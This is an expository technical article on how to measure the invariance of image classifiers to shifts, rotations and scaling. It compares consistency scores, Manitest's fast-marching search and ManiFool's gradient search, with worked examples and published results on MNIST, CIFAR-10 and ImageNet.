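# Measuring the geometric invariance of image classifiers

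## What an invariance measurement has to specify

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "otter". It is geometrically invariant if the label stays the same when the picture shifts, turns, changes size or tilts a little. A golf ball two pixels further to the left is still a golf ball, but neural networks, which now do most image classification, are only partly invariant. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved pictures by a single pixel. The label changed for 29% of the pictures in one test and 6% in another, which used a network of the same design. The two tests treated the edges of the picture differently and used differently trained copies of the network, so neither figure is very informative without those details.

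A classification network gives each label a number between 0 and 1. The numbers add up to 1, and the network predicts the label with the largest number. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, write this as $\hat{y} = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$, where $x$ is the image and $f_i(x)$ is the number for label $i$, and they call the largest number the confidence. Recording only the top label loses much of this information. If "otter" is at 0.41 and "beaver" at 0.40, a tiny change in the pixels can swap them, while a drop in "otter" from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't change the predicted label.

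### What a transformation does to the pixels

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. Shifting it by a whole pixel moves each number into the next cell without changing its value. Shifting it by half a pixel requires interpolation, because the grid holds no values between cells and software has to estimate them. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, takes a weighted average of the nearest pixels, so a row that reads 0, 0, 100, 100 becomes 0, 50, 100 after a half-pixel shift, which blurs the sharp edge. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, also use sinc interpolation, which treats the pixels as samples of a smooth continuous signal and computes that signal's values at the new positions.

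Rotations, scalings and tilts (a tilt imitates a slight turn of the viewpoint in three dimensions) nearly always move pixels to positions between grid cells, so they blur the image a little as well as moving it. Quarter turns avoid this blur, so Deng and colleagues rotated their test pictures only by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Their results therefore don't directly show how a classifier responds to a small rotation, such as three degrees.

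An invariance measurement also has to specify what happens at the borders. When a picture moves one pixel to the right, its rightmost column drops off and an empty column opens on the left. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) filled this gap in two ways. On small pictures he used a cyclic shift, in which the lost column re-enters on the other side. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, he used a crop shift, which moves the crop window over a larger picture.

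Rotation does more damage to an image. *TSS* (2020), which describes a method for certifying classifiers against such transformations, rotates the image, computes the pixel values by bilinear interpolation, and then blacks out every pixel further from the centre than half the shorter side. The paper notes that a real camera would fill those areas with more of the scene. *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) shows that rotating an image by 45 degrees and back does not recover the original. It recommends using only the central circle of the image, which discards the corners from the start.

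Rotating a photograph in software leaves traces that can reveal the angle. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) trained networks to estimate this angle. Its pipeline cropped out the black borders that rotation creates, but networks trained on the photograph collection COCO still learned to rely on a faint grid in the decoded image, which turns with the content. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to estimate the angle, so its training gives it less reason to use the grid, but the grid is still in its input. Some label changes after a digital rotation may therefore be partly due to the software rather than the rotation itself.

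### Invariance, equivariance and accuracy

Write $T$ for a transformation and $f(x)$ for the predicted label of picture $x$. The classifier is invariant to $T$ if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

for every picture. The correct label does not appear in this definition.

Equivariance is a property of the network's internal layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. Zhang calls a layer $F$ shift-equivariant if $F(T(x)) = T(F(x))$ for every shift $T$, meaning that a shifted picture gives equally shifted features. Equivariant features make it easy to get an invariant output. Azulay and Weiss note that the sum over a feature map does not depend on where the activity is, so a classifier that uses only these sums gives the same output after a shift, as long as nothing moves past the edge.

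Real networks are not fully shift-equivariant because they skip positions to save computation. Suppose a unit detects an eye only when the eye is exactly centred on it, and the network keeps every second position. The network then detects the eye only when it is centred on an even pixel. Pooling, the usual skipping operation, is equivariant only for shifts that are multiples of the skipping distance, although *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) describes it as equivariant by nature.

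A program that outputs "otter" for every picture is perfectly invariant to every transformation, but it is useless as a classifier. Readers therefore have to consider an invariance score alongside an accuracy score, and the two are not independent.

Suppose each picture has one correct label $y$ and the transformation does not alter it. If the predictions for $x$ and $T(x)$ are both correct, they are both $y$, and so they agree. Whenever they disagree, at least one must be wrong. The probability that at least one of two things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives

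$$P\big(f(T(x)) \neq f(x)\big) \;\le\; P\big(f(x) \neq y\big) + P\big(f(T(x)) \neq y\big).$$

The chance that a transformation changes the predicted label is at most the classifier's error rate on the original pictures plus its error rate on the transformed ones. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the same inequality for two separately trained models given the same picture in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. Their argument carries over because it doesn't depend on where the two predictions came from, but it does require that the transformation preserve the true label. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down, for example, makes it a 9, so the predicted label should change.

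The drop in accuracy under a shift, one of the output-level measures that *SEIS* (2026) lists in its overview of the field, gives only a loose lower bound on the rate of label changes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which can disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%. The same range applies to a single classifier that is 91% accurate on original pictures and 90% accurate on shifted ones. The rate is 1% when every picture that was wrong before the shift keeps its wrong label and only 1% of pictures go from right to wrong. It is 19% when no picture is misclassified both before and after the shift. A classifier can also lose no accuracy under a shift and still relabel many pictures, if it corrects as many errors as it introduces.

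Michaeli and Soudry tested two sizes of XCiT, a transformer, on ImageNet with random cyclic shifts of whole pixels. The smaller model misclassifies 29.6% of unshifted pictures and changes its label on 16.3% when they are shifted. The larger model misclassifies 18.0% and changes its label on 8.6%. If errors are about as common on shifted pictures, the bound would permit change rates of up to about 59% and 36%. Both models' change rates are far below these limits, and the change rate falls roughly in proportion to the error rate.

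Deng and colleagues compared 150 ImageNet models and found a correlation above 0.915 between accuracy (on a stretched scale) and rotation invariance. Their invariance score is zero when the predicted labels for the original and rotated images differ, and otherwise the geometric mean of the two confidences. The score therefore also rises with confidence, so the correlation doesn't reflect label agreement alone. Still, a table that ranks models of very different accuracy by invariance will partly rank them by accuracy.

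Accuracy only partly predicts a classifier's invariance. Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt the smaller XCiT so that its features follow shifts closely. Its accuracy barely changed, from 70.4% to 70.5%, but the rate of label changes fell from 16.3% to 0.8%. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, had already reported pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy and different invariance. Measuring invariance therefore adds information that accuracy doesn't provide, especially when the models being compared are about equally accurate.

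### The choices behind a score

Anyone who measures invariance has to decide which range of transformations to test, how to sample from it, how to handle the image borders, what counts as a failure, and how to combine thousands of outcomes into one number.

The transformation range is the set of shifts, rotations, scalings or tilts that the test allows. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) allows rotations of up to 30 degrees for all images, with shifts of up to 3 pixels for images 28 or 32 pixels wide and up to 24 pixels for images 299 pixels wide. The 24-pixel limit is eight times larger than the 3-pixel limit, but it is a smaller share of the image width (8%, compared with 9% for 32-pixel images and 11% for 28-pixel images).

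A measurement also has to specify whether it includes shifts by fractions of a pixel, because a model can be perfectly invariant to whole-pixel shifts but not to fractional ones. Michaeli and Soudry tested a model that uses adaptive polyphase sampling, a design that guarantees invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. Its predicted label stayed the same for 100% of those shifts but only 94% of half-pixel shifts. For a smaller model of the same design, the half-pixel figure was 87.5%.

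One can choose transformations within the range at random, try every one on a grid, or search for the one that does the most harm. Azulay and Weiss stress that they fixed their one-pixel change in advance and used the same one for every picture, rather than searching for a change that would fool the network. A grid can miss label changes that occur between its points. Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel for shifts and π/20 radians, or 9 degrees, for rotations, so they would miss a label change that occurs only at a pure rotation of 4 degrees. One can check for such misses by repeating the test on a finer grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) did this with 7,500 transformations per picture and found accuracy only slightly lower than on the coarser grid. A measurement must also specify whether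 it compares the original with a transformed copy or two transformed copies with each other.

Results can differ by a factor of three between protocols that handle the image border differently. Azulay and Weiss tested one copy of ResNet50, a widely used network, with two protocols that each involve a one-pixel shift. When they cut a random square out of the photograph and moved the square by a pixel, the label changed for 6.1% of pictures. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it there by a pixel, the label changed for 20%. The black border probably doesn't account for the whole difference, since the shrunken object is also smaller than most objects in the training images. Both protocols have defects, because cropping removes part of the scene and gives the two copies slightly different content at the edge, while embedding keeps the whole scene but surrounds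 it with an unusual background.

Papers differ in what they count as a failure, and they are less likely to state this difference than any other. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish two quantities. The first is the probability that the prediction for an altered picture is correct, $f(T(x)) = y$. The second is the probability that it matches the prediction for the original, $f(T(x)) = f(x)$, whether or not that prediction is correct. Only the second measures invariance, and it can be computed on unlabelled pictures.

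Some studies use finer criteria than whether the top label changes. Azulay and Weiss also recorded how far the probability of the original top label moved, to check that the label changes were not all near-ties. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, also tested whether the network's internal representation of a picture still had the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 others. They used only pictures in which the object stays fully visible in every crop, which supports the assumption that the correct label stays the same.

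Last comes the summary, and it happens twice, over transformations and then over pictures. For a single picture $x$ and a set $S$ of allowed transformations, leaving out the one that does nothing, the change share is

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{number of } T \text{ in } S \text{ with } f(T(x)) \neq f(x)}{\text{number of } T \text{ in } S}.$$

Averaging $s(x)$ over pictures gives the chance that a random transformation changes the label of a random picture. Counting the pictures with $s(x) = 0$ gives the share whose label stays the same throughout the range. Fawzi and Frossard instead measure how far each picture must be transformed before its label changes, following the path of gradually transformed pictures, and average those distances. Hendrycks and Dietterich count changes between neighbouring frames of a slow movement and divide by the count for AlexNet, an older network.

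### Two classifiers and one picture

An invented example shows how much depends on these choices. Two classifiers both give an unshifted picture the label A. A tester then shifts it sideways by up to 5 pixels in either direction and records each classifier's label at every position.

| Shift in pixels | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
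| Classifier 1 | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Classifier 2 | B | B | B | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |

Classifier 1 has a single odd failure close to the starting point. Classifier 2 is steady near the middle and gives way on both sides. The same 22 labels produce these scores:

| Measure | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest label change | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | Classifier 2 |
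| Change share, shifts up to 5 pixels | 10% | 60% | Classifier 1 |
| Change share, shifts up to 2 pixels | 25% | 0% | Classifier 2 |
| Label changes between neighbouring positions | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Tie |
| Label survives every shift up to 2 pixels | No | Yes | Classifier 2 |
| Label survives every shift up to 5 pixels | No | No | Tie |

The ranking by change share reverses when the range shrinks from 5 pixels to 2, although the formula stays the same. The classifiers tie on the count over neighbouring positions because it counts switches between A and B, and an isolated failure produces two switches, as do two long runs of failure at the ends of the range. The survival test no longer distinguishes the classifiers at 5 pixels, since one failure in ten positions counts the same as six.

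The result also depends, though less, on how the tester pairs the copies. If the tester compares the unshifted picture with a randomly chosen shifted copy, the labels agree 90% of the time for Classifier 1 and 40% for Classifier 2. If the tester instead draws two of the eleven positions independently, the labels agree about 83% and 50% of the time. Classifier 2's rate rises because two copies that are both labelled B now count as agreeing.

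None of these scores depends on the picture's correct label. If that label is A, Classifier 1 is right at ten of the eleven positions and Classifier 2 at five. If it is B, Classifier 1 is right at one position and Classifier 2 at six. In that case both are wrong on the unshifted picture, and most of the label changes that count against Classifier 2 correct that error.

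## The smallest transformation that changes the label

The smallest shift that changed the label was 2 pixels for one of the invented classifiers and 3 for the other. These distances were easy to find because the picture only moved sideways. If the picture can also rotate and change size, a 3-pixel shift, a 10-degree rotation, and a smaller amount of both might all change the label, and it is less clear which is the smallest. Fawzi and Frossard defined a distance that covers all of these cases. Their method, Manitest, searches for the minimal transformation, which is the label-changing transformation with the shortest distance.

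Write $e$ for the transformation that leaves the picture as it is (the identity) and $d(e,T)$ for the distance from $e$ to a transformation $T$. The score of a picture $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{T}\ \frac{d(e,T)}{\lVert x\rVert} \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(T(x)) \neq f(x),$$

where the norm $\lVert x\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If every pixel value doubles, the distance and the norm both double, so dividing by the norm removes the effect of overall brightness. The classifier's score is the average of $\Delta(x)$ over a sample of pictures. A higher average means more invariance.

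### Measuring distance along a path

The simplest candidate for $d$ is the distance between the transformations' parameters (pixels of shift, degrees of rotation and scale factors). Combining them requires a conversion rate between pixels and degrees, and any fixed rate is arbitrary. *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017) gives the example of a 50-pixel shift and a quarter turn, which have no natural order of size. The rate should also depend on the picture, because a quarter turn leaves a centred disc unchanged but makes a vertical bar horizontal.

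Another candidate is pixel distance, the norm of the difference between the original and the transformed picture. It has a single unit and depends on the picture. However, it stops growing once the object no longer overlaps its old position. Fawzi and Frossard compare an object moved up slightly, just clear of its old position, with the same object after a large shift and rotation. Both are equally far from the original in pixel distance, but a classifier that recognises the second is clearly more robust.

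Their solution is the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path from the original to the transformed picture when every point on the path is itself a transformed version of the picture. One can imagine a film in which the picture gradually moves and turns, and add up the pixel distances between each frame and the next. If $x_{\gamma(t)}$ is the picture at time $t$, the length of the film $\gamma$ is

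$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\, x_{\gamma(t)} \right\rVert dt,$$

and the geodesic distance is the smallest length among all films with the same first and last frame.

Suppose a one-row picture has a single white pixel of value 1 on a black background, and only sideways shifts with bilinear interpolation are allowed. As the white pixel moves into the next cell, the old cell fades from 1 to 0 while the new one brightens from 0 to 1, which adds $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, to the path length. After a ten-pixel shift, the path length is 14.1, but the plain pixel distance is still 1.41, the same as after one pixel.

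A small step $v$ in the parameters lengthens the path by $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$, where $G$ is a matrix computed from the picture. With rotation alone, $G$ is a single number, the squared norm of the rate at which the picture changes per unit of angle. With two parameters, $G$ also has entries that measure how much their effects on the pixels overlap. $G$ puts the parameters on a common scale, which parameter distance does not do, and Manitest recomputes it for each picture and at each point on the path.

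### How Manitest searches

Manitest finds the nearest label change with the Fast Marching method, an existing algorithm that tracks a front as it spreads outwards from a starting point. It works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the parameters. Give the identity a distance of 0 and every other grid point a distance of infinity.
2. Among the points that are not yet settled, take the one with the smallest distance and settle it, so that its distance no longer changes.
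3. Apply that transformation to the picture and classify the result. If the label has changed, divide the distance by the picture's norm, return it as the score and stop.
4. Otherwise, compute a new distance for each unsettled neighbour, keep it if it is smaller than the old one, and go back to step 2.

The front settles points in order of distance, so the first point it settles with a changed label is the nearest such point on the grid, if the computed distances are accurate. Manitest generates grid points as it reaches them, so it doesn't process transformations far beyond the answer.

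Step 4 is where Fast Marching differs from Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find shortest routes through a network. Dijkstra's routes have to follow the grid lines, so the opposite corner of a unit square is at a distance of 2. Fast Marching also considers routes that cut across a cell. Given two settled points $a$ and $b$ with distances $U(a)$ and $U(b)$, it estimates the distance to a new point $c$ as

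$$\min_{0\le t\le 1}\; t\,U(a) + (1-t)\,U(b) + \lVert t a + (1-t) b - c\rVert_G ,$$

where the last term is the path cost from a point on the line between $a$ and $b$ to $c$. If $a$ and $b$ are both at distance 1 and steps cost the same in all directions, the best route crosses halfway between them and the estimate is 1.71. The true diagonal is 1.41, so the estimate is still too long, but the error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

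This convergence is guaranteed only when a step adds the same distance in every direction. If a step adds much less distance in one direction than in another, the shortest route may arrive through a point that the front hasn't settled yet. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that their distance doesn't meet this condition. They found that step lengths near the identity usually don't vary enormously with direction, and that the estimates were accurate in practice when the grid was fine enough. They observed this on their own images, so a user with other data would need to check it again.

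Running time is a bigger obstacle. It grows as $N \log N$ with the number $N$ of visited grid points, but exponentially with the number of parameters. In Kanbak's illustration, a search that needs at least 3 iterations with one parameter needs at least 9 with two and 27 with three. Affine transformations, which combine shifts, rotation, shear and separate scaling of width and height, have six parameters. Fawzi and Frossard's own experiments use at most four parameters.

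### Equal accuracy, different scores

The first experiment compared four classifiers on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier, one with a linear decision boundary and one with a curved boundary (the RBF-SVM). The third was a convolutional neural network (CNN) with two hidden layers. The fourth used a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters designed to be stable under small deformations, followed by a simple statistical classifier.

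| | Linear SVM | RBF-SVM | CNN | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, scaling and rotation | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all of these combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The CNN and the scattering classifier make almost the same number of errors, but the scattering classifier's score is about a quarter higher under shifts. The CNN scores slightly higher under scaling and rotation, but the margin is too small to mean much without error bars. For comparison, a digit shifted until it no longer overlaps its original position is at a plain pixel distance of 1.41 times the original's norm.

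For every classifier, the values in the bottom row are lower than those in the two rows above. This is expected, because combining shifts with scaling and rotation still allows every pure shift, so the smallest transformation that changes the label can only get smaller or stay the same size.

*The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) uses a toy example to explain how classifiers with the same error rate can differ so much in robustness. Each picture contains a vertical or horizontal stripe, and the pictures with vertical stripes are imperceptibly brighter. A classifier that checks only the brightness makes no errors, and neither does one that checks the stripe's direction. But a tiny change in brightness can flip the first classifier's label, while the second classifier's label changes only if the stripe changes direction.

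Training data can make up for much of an architecture's lack of invariance. Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the SVMs' training sets, with shifts of up to 3 pixels, scale factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The RBF-SVM's score for combined transformations rose by around 50%, which put it ahead of the CNN, trained without such added digits, and about level with the scattering classifier.

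The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and CNNs with one, two and three hidden layers. Their test errors were 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. Invariance to all three families of transformations increased with each added layer. It increased strongly from two layers to three, although the error fell by only 2.3 points. Depth and accuracy increased together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but such a large last increase is hard to attribute to accuracy alone.

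Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Fawzi and Frossard suggest that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs, but part of the gap may come from the unit of measurement. A photograph with a large pale sky has a high norm but changes little when it shifts, so each pixel of movement adds little to its score. The images themselves are better evidence for their explanation, because the original and its minimally transformed copy are hard to tell apart by eye when the score is average or lower.

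### ManiFool's directed search

Searching with an expanding front is too slow for large networks and for transformations with many parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces it with ManiFool, a search that moves directly toward a label change.

Take a classifier with two labels whose output $f(x)$ is positive for the original label and negative for the other. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the output rises as that pixel gets brighter. Moving the pixels against the gradient lowers the output fastest, but the result would look like the original with noise added, and no shift or rotation produces that. ManiFool therefore projects the gradient onto the changes that geometric transformations can produce. Let $J$ be a matrix with one column per parameter, which holds the rate of change of each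 pixel as that parameter grows. The search direction is

$$u = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top\, \nabla f(x),$$

the combination of parameter changes whose effect on the pixels comes closest to the downhill direction. The product $J^\top J$ is the same matrix $G$ that sets path costs in Manitest.

The columns of $J$ span the tangent space, a flat approximation to the curved set of transformed pictures. A picture moved along this space is no longer an exact transformed copy, just as a point moved along a tangent to a circle leaves the circle. ManiFool avoids this by converting $u$ into a transformation with a matrix exponential and applying it to the picture. If the label is unchanged, it computes a new gradient and takes another step. At each step it tries several step lengths and picks the one that lowers the output most. It also adds a fraction of the previous step, called momentum, to help it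 past places where the output stops falling. Kanbak's thesis, which describes an earlier version, recommends always applying the combined transformation to the original picture, because repeated interpolation would add blur at every step.

With more than two labels, ManiFool runs a separate search towards each of the most probable other labels and keeps the smallest transformation it finds. It measures a transformation's size by treating the direct path as the shortest, cutting that path into short pieces and adding up their pixel distances. Kanbak tested this approximation on 600 random shifts of MNIST digits. The results correlated almost perfectly with Fast Marching distances (0.9988) but were 0.11 lower on average, compared with a mean distance of 2.52.

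ManiFool needs the classifier's gradients, whereas Manitest needs only its labels, so it works on any classifier. The tangent space can also be misleading. If a row of pixels has the values 0, 100, 0, shifting it half a pixel in either direction with bilinear interpolation lowers the middle value to 50. The slopes on the two sides average to zero, so a tangent based on that average predicts no change in the middle pixel.

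Bounja and Sakat (2026) prove in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* that such kinks can affect a classifier's output even for very small transformations, and that the effects of a rotation and a shift don't simply add up. If the rotation moves a pixel 0.3 to the right and the shift moves it 0.3 to the left, the pixel stays where it was and doesn't blur, but the sum of the two separate effects includes a blur from each. In a search on CIFAR-10, transformations chosen with their joint formula changed 51 labels, while those chosen by adding separate effects changed 41. ManiFool starts from the untransformed picture, where every pixel sits on one of these kinks, so its first step may point in a poor direction. It checks the network's actual output as it goes, which should limit the effect of a poor first step.

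### Why a missed change raises the score

Any label-changing transformation that a search finds is at least as far away as the nearest one. Apart from errors in measuring distance, the search can therefore overestimate the distance to the nearest one but never underestimate it, so a poor search makes a classifier look more invariant than it is.

Kanbak and colleagues measured this effect by running ManiFool and Manitest on 1,000 MNIST digits with the same CNN and distance measure.

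| Allowed transformations | ManiFool score | Time per picture | Manitest score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotation | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scaling | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotation and scaling | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's scores are 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's. Manitest is the better choice for shifts alone, because ManiFool is less accurate and barely faster. For transformations with three or four parameters, ManiFool is about six to ten times as fast and only modestly less accurate. Manitest isn't exact either, and Kanbak notes that ManiFool sometimes found a smaller transformation between Manitest's grid points.

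The earlier version in the thesis did much worse. It found a label change for only 60.7% of digits under shifts, because it often got stuck at a point where no small step lowered the output further. Its average covers only the successes, and on those digits it was 19% higher than Manitest's (1.63 compared with 1.38). If the search fails mostly on digits whose nearest label change is far away, leaving out the failures also makes the average too low for the full set of digits, which partly hides the overestimate.

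Kanbak also tried a method that alternates between adding noise that pushes the picture towards another label and finding the transformed copy closest to the noisy picture. It found shifts that changed the label for 99.9% of digits, but the average distance was 2.05. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a search finds the smallest change.

These errors matter most when someone compares two networks. If both searches overshoot by the same 5%, the ranking doesn't change. But if one network's gradients are less useful for finding label changes, the search will overshoot more on that network and give it an undeserved advantage. A tester can check for this by running Manitest on a subset of the pictures, using transformations with only two or three parameters so that the computation is feasible, and seeing whether the ranking stays the same.

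### Larger networks and retraining

ManiFool made it practical to score networks trained on ImageNet. Kanbak and colleagues used 5,000 validation photographs and seven networks: AlexNet, three sizes of ResNet and three sizes of VGG. Within the ResNet and VGG families, deeper networks scored higher. Depth didn't determine the order across families, since ResNet-18 has more layers than VGG-16 but scored lower. The number of parameters doesn't explain the ranking either, because VGG-16 has more parameters than ResNet-50 but scored lower. The paper presents the scores in a bar chart without printed values, so the order of the networks is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

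Differences in accuracy again complicate the comparison within a family. In Kanbak's thesis, the deeper ResNets are also more accurate, with error rates of 30.2% for ResNet-18, 26.7% for ResNet-34 and 23.9% for ResNet-50.

Kanbak and colleagues then took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on pictures that ManiFool had transformed just far enough to change the label. One extra pass through the data raised the score for affine transformations from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra pass on pictures with random transformations of a similar size raised it to 1.55, and one on the ordinary training pictures left it at 1.10. Random transformations gave about two thirds of the improvement and take much less computation to produce. Retraining with ManiFool lowered test accuracy by 0.6 points.

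The retrained network probably did become more invariant, because it also changed its label far less often under random affine transformations, which involve no search. The ManiFool score alone is weaker evidence, since ManiFool also produced the training pictures and the network might only have become harder for it to search.

Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, applied the idea to medical images. They transformed each training picture until a separate classifier changed its label, then added the version from just before the change to the training set. On photographs of skin lesions, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 81.3% of test pictures correctly, compared with 78.6% after ordinary random augmentation. When the test pictures underwent random affine transformations,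 the figures were 79.0% and 69.6%. On untransformed mammograms, however, the Inception network's accuracy was 84.5% with either method. These accuracy figures show that minimal transformations are useful for training, but they provide little evidence about how well the score measures invariance.

The original software no longer seems to be maintained. C4DT's catalogue entry, *ManiFool* (2019), last updated in March 2024, lists the project as inactive.

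### What a score means in pixels and degrees

The score's main advantage is that it puts different transformations on one scale. A CNN that scores 1.7 for shifts and 1.9 for scaling and rotation tolerates slightly more change in appearance from scaling and rotation than from shifts. Measuring shifts in pixels and rotations in degrees would not allow this comparison.

The disadvantage is that you can't convert a score of 1.7 into pixels without knowing the images. In the one-row example, the single white pixel has a norm of 1, so its score rises by 1.41 for each pixel of shift. If the row instead contains a bar of eight white pixels, only the two ends of the bar change as it moves. The path still grows by 1.41 per pixel, but the norm is 2.83, so the score rises by only 0.5. A score of 2 therefore means a shift of 1.4 pixels for the single pixel and 4 pixels for the bar.

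A tester who needs results in ordinary units can report the parameters of each minimal transformation alongside its score, or allow only one kind of transformation. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) takes a related approach with software that estimates position and orientation. It widens the permitted rotation step by step, up to 45 degrees, so its results are in degrees.

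Averaging also hides variation between images. The supplementary material for *Geometric robustness of deep networks* shows individual photographs with ResNet-18's scores for combined shifts, rotation and scaling. The label for a golf ball changed to "baseball" at a score of 7.47, while the label for a rocking chair changed to "patio" at 0.11. These scores differ by a factor of almost 70, though the examples were selected rather than randomly sampled. A classifier that scores 2 on every image has the same average as one that scores 0.1 on half of them and 3.9 on the rest, but the second would be far more troublesome to use.

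Plotting the share of pictures whose score exceeds $r$, for every distance $r$, would reveal the difference. The average score is the area under that curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x)] = \int_0^\infty P\big(\Delta(x) > r\big)\, dr.$$

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends this kind of curve for a related problem, small changes to pixel values. The curve shows the share of pictures still classified correctly as the permitted change grows. Searches for the smallest harmful change already provide all the data for such a curve, so drawing one for geometric transformations would need no extra computation.

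Even the full curve would not show how common label changes are for a given picture. In the invented example, the nearest label change is farther away for Classifier 2 than for Classifier 1, although Classifier 2 changes its label for six times as many of the shifts up to 5 pixels. The smallest transformation that changes the label may also combine shift, rotation and scaling in a way that seldom occurs in practice, and as Fawzi and colleagues point out, the transformed picture need not resemble anything in the data. Kanbak and colleagues also scored the ImageNet networks using random transformations, and the resulting ranking was somewhat different.

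## Agreement between shifted copies of an image

A classifier's consistency is how often its predicted label stays the same when a tester shifts an image at random many times. It measures how well the classifier tolerates ordinary movement. Consistency has become the main measure of shift invariance, and computing it requires no gradients, search or correct labels.

### Two ways to pair the copies

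Papers use the word "consistency" for two different quantities. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, compare the original picture with a shifted copy. Zhang compares two copies, each with its own random shift. In symbols, with the probability taken over pictures and shifts, the two quantities are

$$C_1 = P\big(f(x) = f(T(x))\big), \qquad C_2 = P\big(f(T_1(x)) = f(T_2(x))\big).$$

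Suppose 95% of the allowed shifts preserve a picture's original label and the other 5% all produce the same wrong one. Then $C_1$ for this picture is 95%. Two randomly shifted copies agree if both get the original label or both get the wrong one, so $C_2$ is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%. The rate of disagreement nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%, because either copy can be the one with the wrong label.

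No formula converts one average into the other. If both use the same shifts, $C_2$ is at least $C_1^2$, but it can be as high as 100%. A classifier with a $C_1$ of 95% might behave like the example on every picture. Or it might change its label for 5% of the pictures under every shift, but give all shifted copies of each picture the same new label, so any two shifted copies agree.

The two forms also test different distances. If sideways shifts range from −5 to 5 pixels, a random copy is on average 2.7 pixels from the original and never more than 5. Two random copies are on average 3.6 pixels apart and can be up to 10 apart.

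Azulay and Weiss use a third arrangement, in which the first copy has a random position and the second is always one pixel away. For the ResNet50 supplied with the software library PyTorch, consistency is 93.9% in their crop test and 89.2% in Zhang's test of two random crops. These results don't conflict, because the tests use different displacements.

### One-pixel changes to ImageNet photographs

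Azulay and Weiss showed 1,000 random ImageNet photographs to six trained networks, three from PyTorch and three from another library, Keras. They changed each photograph by one pixel in four ways:

- **Crop:** move a randomly chosen square crop diagonally by one pixel.
- **Black embedding:** shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels and move it by one pixel on a black background 224 pixels wide.
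- **Inpainted embedding:** do the same, but fill the background with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
- **Resize:** keep the photograph in place on the black background and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

They recorded how often the top label changed. Their check for near-ties was the mean absolute change in the probability of the original top label,

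$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\, f_{k_i}(x_i) - f_{k_i}(x_i') \,\big|,$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the two versions of photograph $i$ and $k_i$ is the top label for the first version. The table gives the results for the PyTorch networks, with those for the Keras versions in brackets.

| | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changes, crop | 6.2% (5%) | 6.1% (14%) | 6.8% |
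| Label changes, black embedding | 18% (11%) | 20% (29%) | 19% |
| Mean absolute change, crop | 0.038 (0.027) | 0.040 (0.058) | 0.045 |
| Mean absolute change, black embedding | 0.060 (0.030) | 0.086 (0.093) | 0.079 |

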